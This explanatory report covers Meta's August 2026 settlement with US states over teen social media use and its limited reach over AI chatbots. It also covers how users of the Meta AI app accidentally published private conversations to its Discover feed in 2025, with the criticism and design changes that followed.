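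Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, told Gioino that the state had also secured "a direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors", and expressed regret that a national settlement lacked such a ban. By then he was drafting state legislation to extend child safety protections to AI chatbots.

### The August 2026 settlement

Meta reached that settlement in August 2026, less than ten days into a trial in Oakland, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Texas separately settled for more than $1 billion. About $5 billion of the $17.1 billion depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting comparable obligations (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026).

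The settlement is already in force. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the judgment on 26 August, the same day the parties requested it, as MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026) confirms.

Its main terms have little to do with chatbots. Meta must by default limit teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, block them between midnight and 6 am, and hide the number of likes on posts. The states filed their complaint in October 2023, only a month after Meta launched its first AI characters. As summarised in the state attorneys general and Meta's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), the complaint alleged that Meta had drawn young people into compulsive use of Facebook and Instagram, misled the public about the risks and collected data from children under 13, but it made no claim about sexual role-play with a chatbot.

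The settlement's definition of covered platforms excludes direct messaging such as Messenger. Meta said in its statement on the agreement that direct messaging is also exempt from the time limit, the night block and a school-hours mode. People talk to AI characters through messaging, so if Meta lets teenagers use the characters again, a teenager who has used up two hours on Instagram could probably keep chatting with one.

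The published terms mention AI chatbots in only one place. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) describes a test of whether a new social media service counts as a competitor of Meta's, and the test excludes products that are primarily AI chatbots. The main obligations don't restrict what a chatbot may say to a minor.

The rules on checking users' ages may help indirectly. Within a year, Meta must apply an age check to every covered user in the participating states. If it uses a commercially available method, that method must mistake no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds, and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds, for adults. Meta's pause on the characters depends on recognising teenagers who claim to be adults, so if the company uses the better checks for its chatbots too, fewer teenagers should reach the characters.

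The states also kept the right to bring claims arising from investigations into Meta's products or business practices named in a letter dated 25 August 2026 from Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser. The letter is not attached to the published agreement, so it is not publicly known whether it names chatbots. There is some reason to suspect that it does. When the settlement was announced, Weiser said that "AI chatbots pose a comparable concern", though he was talking about the industry as a whole, and his remark doesn't establish that Colorado was investigating Meta's characters. Whitford and Miller (2026), in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, also expected the states to turn to chatbot developers next.

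## How private conversations reached the Meta AI app's Discover feed

In spring 2025, users of the Meta AI app published conversations about their health, legal troubles and families, apparently by mistake. They had been talking to the Meta AI assistant rather than an AI character. The harm came from the app's design, in which an ordinary-looking share button led to a public feed.

Meta launched the app on 29 April 2025 with voice conversations with the assistant and a "Discover" feed, which was also on the meta.ai website. Axios' *New Meta app aims to make AI a social experience* (2025) described the feed as part of an effort to make AI use more social. In its launch post, Meta (2025) invited people to browse the best prompts others had shared and "remix" them. This was a reasonable idea, since many people don't know what to ask a chatbot and examples help. Meta promised that "nothing is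 shared to your feed unless you choose to post it".

Meta merged the new app with Meta View, which owners of its Ray-Ban glasses used to manage their devices. Existing owners therefore got the feed through an update, even if they had not been looking for a chatbot with a social feed.

### From a private chat to a public post

Publishing a conversation that spring went roughly as follows:

1. The user typed or spoke to the assistant. Other users could not see the conversation.
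2. The user tapped a Share button, which SiliconANGLE (2025) located in the top right corner of the chat window.
3. The app showed a preview of the post, according to Malwarebytes' *Your Meta AI chats might be public, and it’s not a bug* (2025).
4. The user tapped a second button to publish. TechRadar's *I don't like the idea of my conversations with Meta AI* gives its label as "Post to feed".
5. The conversation appeared in the Discover feed, where anyone could read it.

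The Share button was the easiest step to misread. It led to a public feed. Android Authority's *Meta AI’s public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025) pointed out that ChatGPT and Gemini share chats only through links that the user chooses to create. PCMag, cited by SiliconANGLE, found that Meta's button did not indicate where the post would appear, which became clear only after posting. Many users seem to have thought they were saving the chat for themselves.

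The preview probably did little to correct them, because a chat preview looks much the same whether the app is about to save the chat or publish it. The "Post to feed" label was more informative, but it didn't indicate who could see the feed, and Meta had called it "your feed" in its launch post.

A published chat could also reveal who had written it, even if the text contained no name. People logged in to the app with their Instagram or Facebook accounts, and 404 Media's *Meta Invents New Way to Humiliate Users With Feed of People's Chats* reported that almost all the personal chats were easy to connect to real people. eWeek reported that some posts led to Instagram profiles showing the user's full name. Someone who recognised a name could learn about a neighbour's illness or a colleague's dispute with an employer. Malwarebytes' researcher opened one sensitive conversation without logging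 in.

### What reporters found in the feed

Fast Company Middle East warned of a "slow-motion privacy disaster" soon after the launch, when spoken questions were already appearing in the feed. Wider coverage followed in June, after the X user Justine Moore and others posted examples.

Medical questions were common. Engadget's *Meta warns users to 'avoid sharing personal or sensitive information'* described requests for advice on bowel problems, and Digital Watch's *Meta AI adds pop-up warning after users share sensitive info* reported attempts at self-diagnosis. Other users wanted legal help. Malwarebytes found people drafting court statements and letters to end a tenancy, and one preparing for arbitration over a lost job. Another user asked whether a relative could be liable for an employer's unpaid taxes.

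Users also discussed affairs and break-ups, and some uploaded private photos for editing. City AM's *Inside the privacy risks of Meta’s new AI app* described school disciplinary forms and vets' bills with home addresses on them. Some posts included audio of the user speaking, which can expose more than a transcript because friends or relatives may recognise the voice.

Much of the feed was harmless. 404 Media also found many requests for odd or sentimental pictures, which were presumably closer to what Meta intended for the feed.

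Reporters mostly inferred from the content of the posts that people had shared them by accident, since few people would knowingly publish their tax problems under an account that carries their name. The strongest evidence is a user who added "keep this private" to his public posts, apparently to hide them. Another user asked the assistant to delete his phone number, and that request also appeared in the feed.

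Other cases are less certain. BGR said some users might not care, and a few may have been joking. Moore's impression that the feed was "almost entirely boomers" came from browsing, so it is weak evidence about who made the mistake.

Nobody outside Meta seems to know how many people posted conversations by mistake. Reporters picked out the most striking posts, so their examples can't show what share of the feed was accidental. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that about 6.5 million people had installed the app, a tiny number compared with the assistant's total user base across Meta's products. SiliconANGLE reasonably took this to limit the scale of the problem, but if one in a thousand of those people had posted something by mistake, 6,500 people would have been exposed.

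### Meta's defence and the criticism of the design

Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts told WIRED that chats were private unless users went through a multistep process to share them. City AM reported that Meta counted four steps, while Android Authority counted two and noted a "small disclaimer". The difference probably depends on whether viewing a preview counts as a step.

Meta was right that the app did not publish conversations automatically. In every account of the sharing process, users had to tap at least twice to post one. Some of the coverage obscured this. The Independent, for example, wrote that the app "uploads requests to a public feed", which could suggest that it published everything.

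But the number of taps needed to share a chat doesn't show whether users understood what they were doing. Someone who believes that sharing a chat means saving it will tap through four screens almost as readily as two, unless one of them corrects the mistake. Rachel Tobac, a security expert quoted by Engadget, argued that people have a settled idea of how chatbots work and don't expect their prompts to appear in a social feed. An app that works differently needs clearer explanations than one that works as people expect.

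OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT that summer. Users could opt in to making shared chats discoverable by search engines, and a disclaimer told them that the chats could appear in search results. Google still indexed more than 4,500 conversations, some of them highly personal, according to Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*. OpenAI withdrew the option and conceded that the feature had created too many opportunities for accidental sharing. This is fairly strong evidence that opting in doesn't prove users understood what they were doing, and it suggests that a better warning alone might not have solved Meta's problem either.

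The most organised criticism came from the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the Firefox browser. In its first petition, *Meta*, the foundation demanded that the company shut down the feed until it had real privacy protections, disclose how many users had unknowingly shared private information, and notify everyone affected. It also called for all chats to be private by default, with public sharing available only to users who had knowingly turned it on, and for an easy way to keep personal data out of AI training.

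By 12 June more than 10,000 people had signed and Meta had contacted the organisers. The Mozilla Foundation then replaced its demands with four narrower ones:

- clear visual signs that a chat is about to become public
- better explanations when users share and wherever shared chats appear
- familiar controls, such as a phone's standard sharing menu
- notices to people who had already shared chats, with instructions for deleting them

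The revision dropped the call for a shutdown and the demand for a count, and it fitted the facts better. The first version accused Meta of "quietly turning private AI chats into public content", while the second described a feed of conversations "posted by users" and blamed the interface for misleading them. The second criticism is stronger because Meta can't answer it by saying that chats are private by default.

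### A separate security flaw

Meta said the Discover feed's behaviour was not a bug. The company did have a separate bug in the same period, which is easy to confuse with the feed because it was reported in July 2025. In late December 2024, Sandeep Hodkasia, founder of the security company AppSecure, found that a logged-in user could retrieve other people's prompts and the assistant's replies. According to AppSecure, Meta's servers did not check whether the person requesting a prompt was its owner.

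Meta fixed the flaw on 24 January 2025, three months before it launched the app, and paid Hodkasia $10,000. TechRadar reported no known abuse of the flaw. Malwarebytes' *Meta AI chatbot bug could have allowed anyone to see private conversations* (2025) stressed that the flaw put conversations at risk that users had never shared. Users could not have prevented this by being careful. Unlike the flaw, the Discover feed is known to have exposed people's private lives, and it worked as Meta intended.

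### What Meta changed

In mid-June 2025 Business Insider noticed a more explicit warning in the app. After tapping Share, users now read that "prompts you post are public and visible to everyone," that Meta might suggest their prompts in its other apps, and that they should avoid sharing sensitive information. The "Post to feed" button also stayed grey until the user tapped the screen again, according to Beebom's *Meta AI App Now Warns Users Before Sharing Private Interactions*.

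The warning gave users the information they most needed when they needed it, but Engadget found that it seemed to appear only the first time someone shared a chat. On 3 July the Mozilla Foundation complained that Meta had shown a mandatory warning screen only "briefly" and asked for a permanent one. Meta may have withdrawn the screen, or people who had already shared something may have stopped seeing it. Mozilla was also still asking Meta to notify people who had posted before the change.

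Users who suspected they had shared a chat by mistake could check their history. According to Make Tech Easier's *Master These Tricks to Keep Your Meta AI Chats Private*, the app marked shared chats there with a blue "Public" tag and had a setting that made all of a user's public prompts private at once. These controls helped people who had read the news, but those who still thought "Share" only saved a chat had no reason to look for them.

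Engadget, citing Business Insider, reported that the feed now seemed to show AI-generated images and video rather than text conversations. CPO Magazine's *Meta AI Adds Warning That All Prompts, Including Those With Personal Information* found mostly posts from official Meta accounts, with an occasional conversation from an ordinary user. Meta did not explain the change to Engadget, but with other material filling the feed, fewer people would have seen accidental posts.

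Google had indexed chats from the Discover feed, and in August Meta was still allowing search engines to index them, Nolan reported, citing Business Insider. Making a chat private at that point would not have removed it from the rest of the internet or deleted copies that people had already saved.

### What users can publish now

In September 2025 Meta put Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, at the centre of the app. Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) does not mention Discover. Android Central's *Meta AI app has a new 'Vibes' feed, full of AI-generated videos* described the new feed as joining the old one, so Meta may have run both for a while. By October the app opened straight into an endless stream of videos, as Ella Dorn found when she downloaded it for the *New Statesman* (Dorn, 2025, *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta’s new AI slop feed*).

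Under Meta's current instructions, users can post only AI-generated videos to the feeds, and must animate a still image before posting it. This prevents text conversations from reaching the public as they did in 2025, and is more reliable than any warning. Meta presented Vibes as a creative tool, though, so the privacy benefit may have been incidental. Meta also treats sharing a conversation separately from posting a video, so the change to the feed doesn't mean that every shared chat is private.

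In 2025 the Meta AI app's "Delete all prompts" command also erased prompts that the user had posted, according to TechRadar. The equivalent command now leaves public posts in place, and users must remove them separately. Meta explains this on its help page, but people who delete their chat history could easily assume that their posts are gone too.

### Privacy law

City AM reported early in the controversy that Meta had not been accused of breaking US or UK privacy law. Regulators may have opened inquiries later, since they often do so without announcing them. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, told the newspaper that a confusing interface can be a compliance risk even when a company includes warnings.

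The question would arise most directly under the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, because informed consent is among its principles. A regulator would have to decide whether people consented to publication when they tapped a button they thought would save a chat. The extra taps would help Meta's case, but the June warning might hurt it by showing how easily Meta could have explained the feed from the start. Meta's argument that users opted in also doesn't cover the relatives, partners and colleagues they discussed in these chats, who had no chance to opt in.
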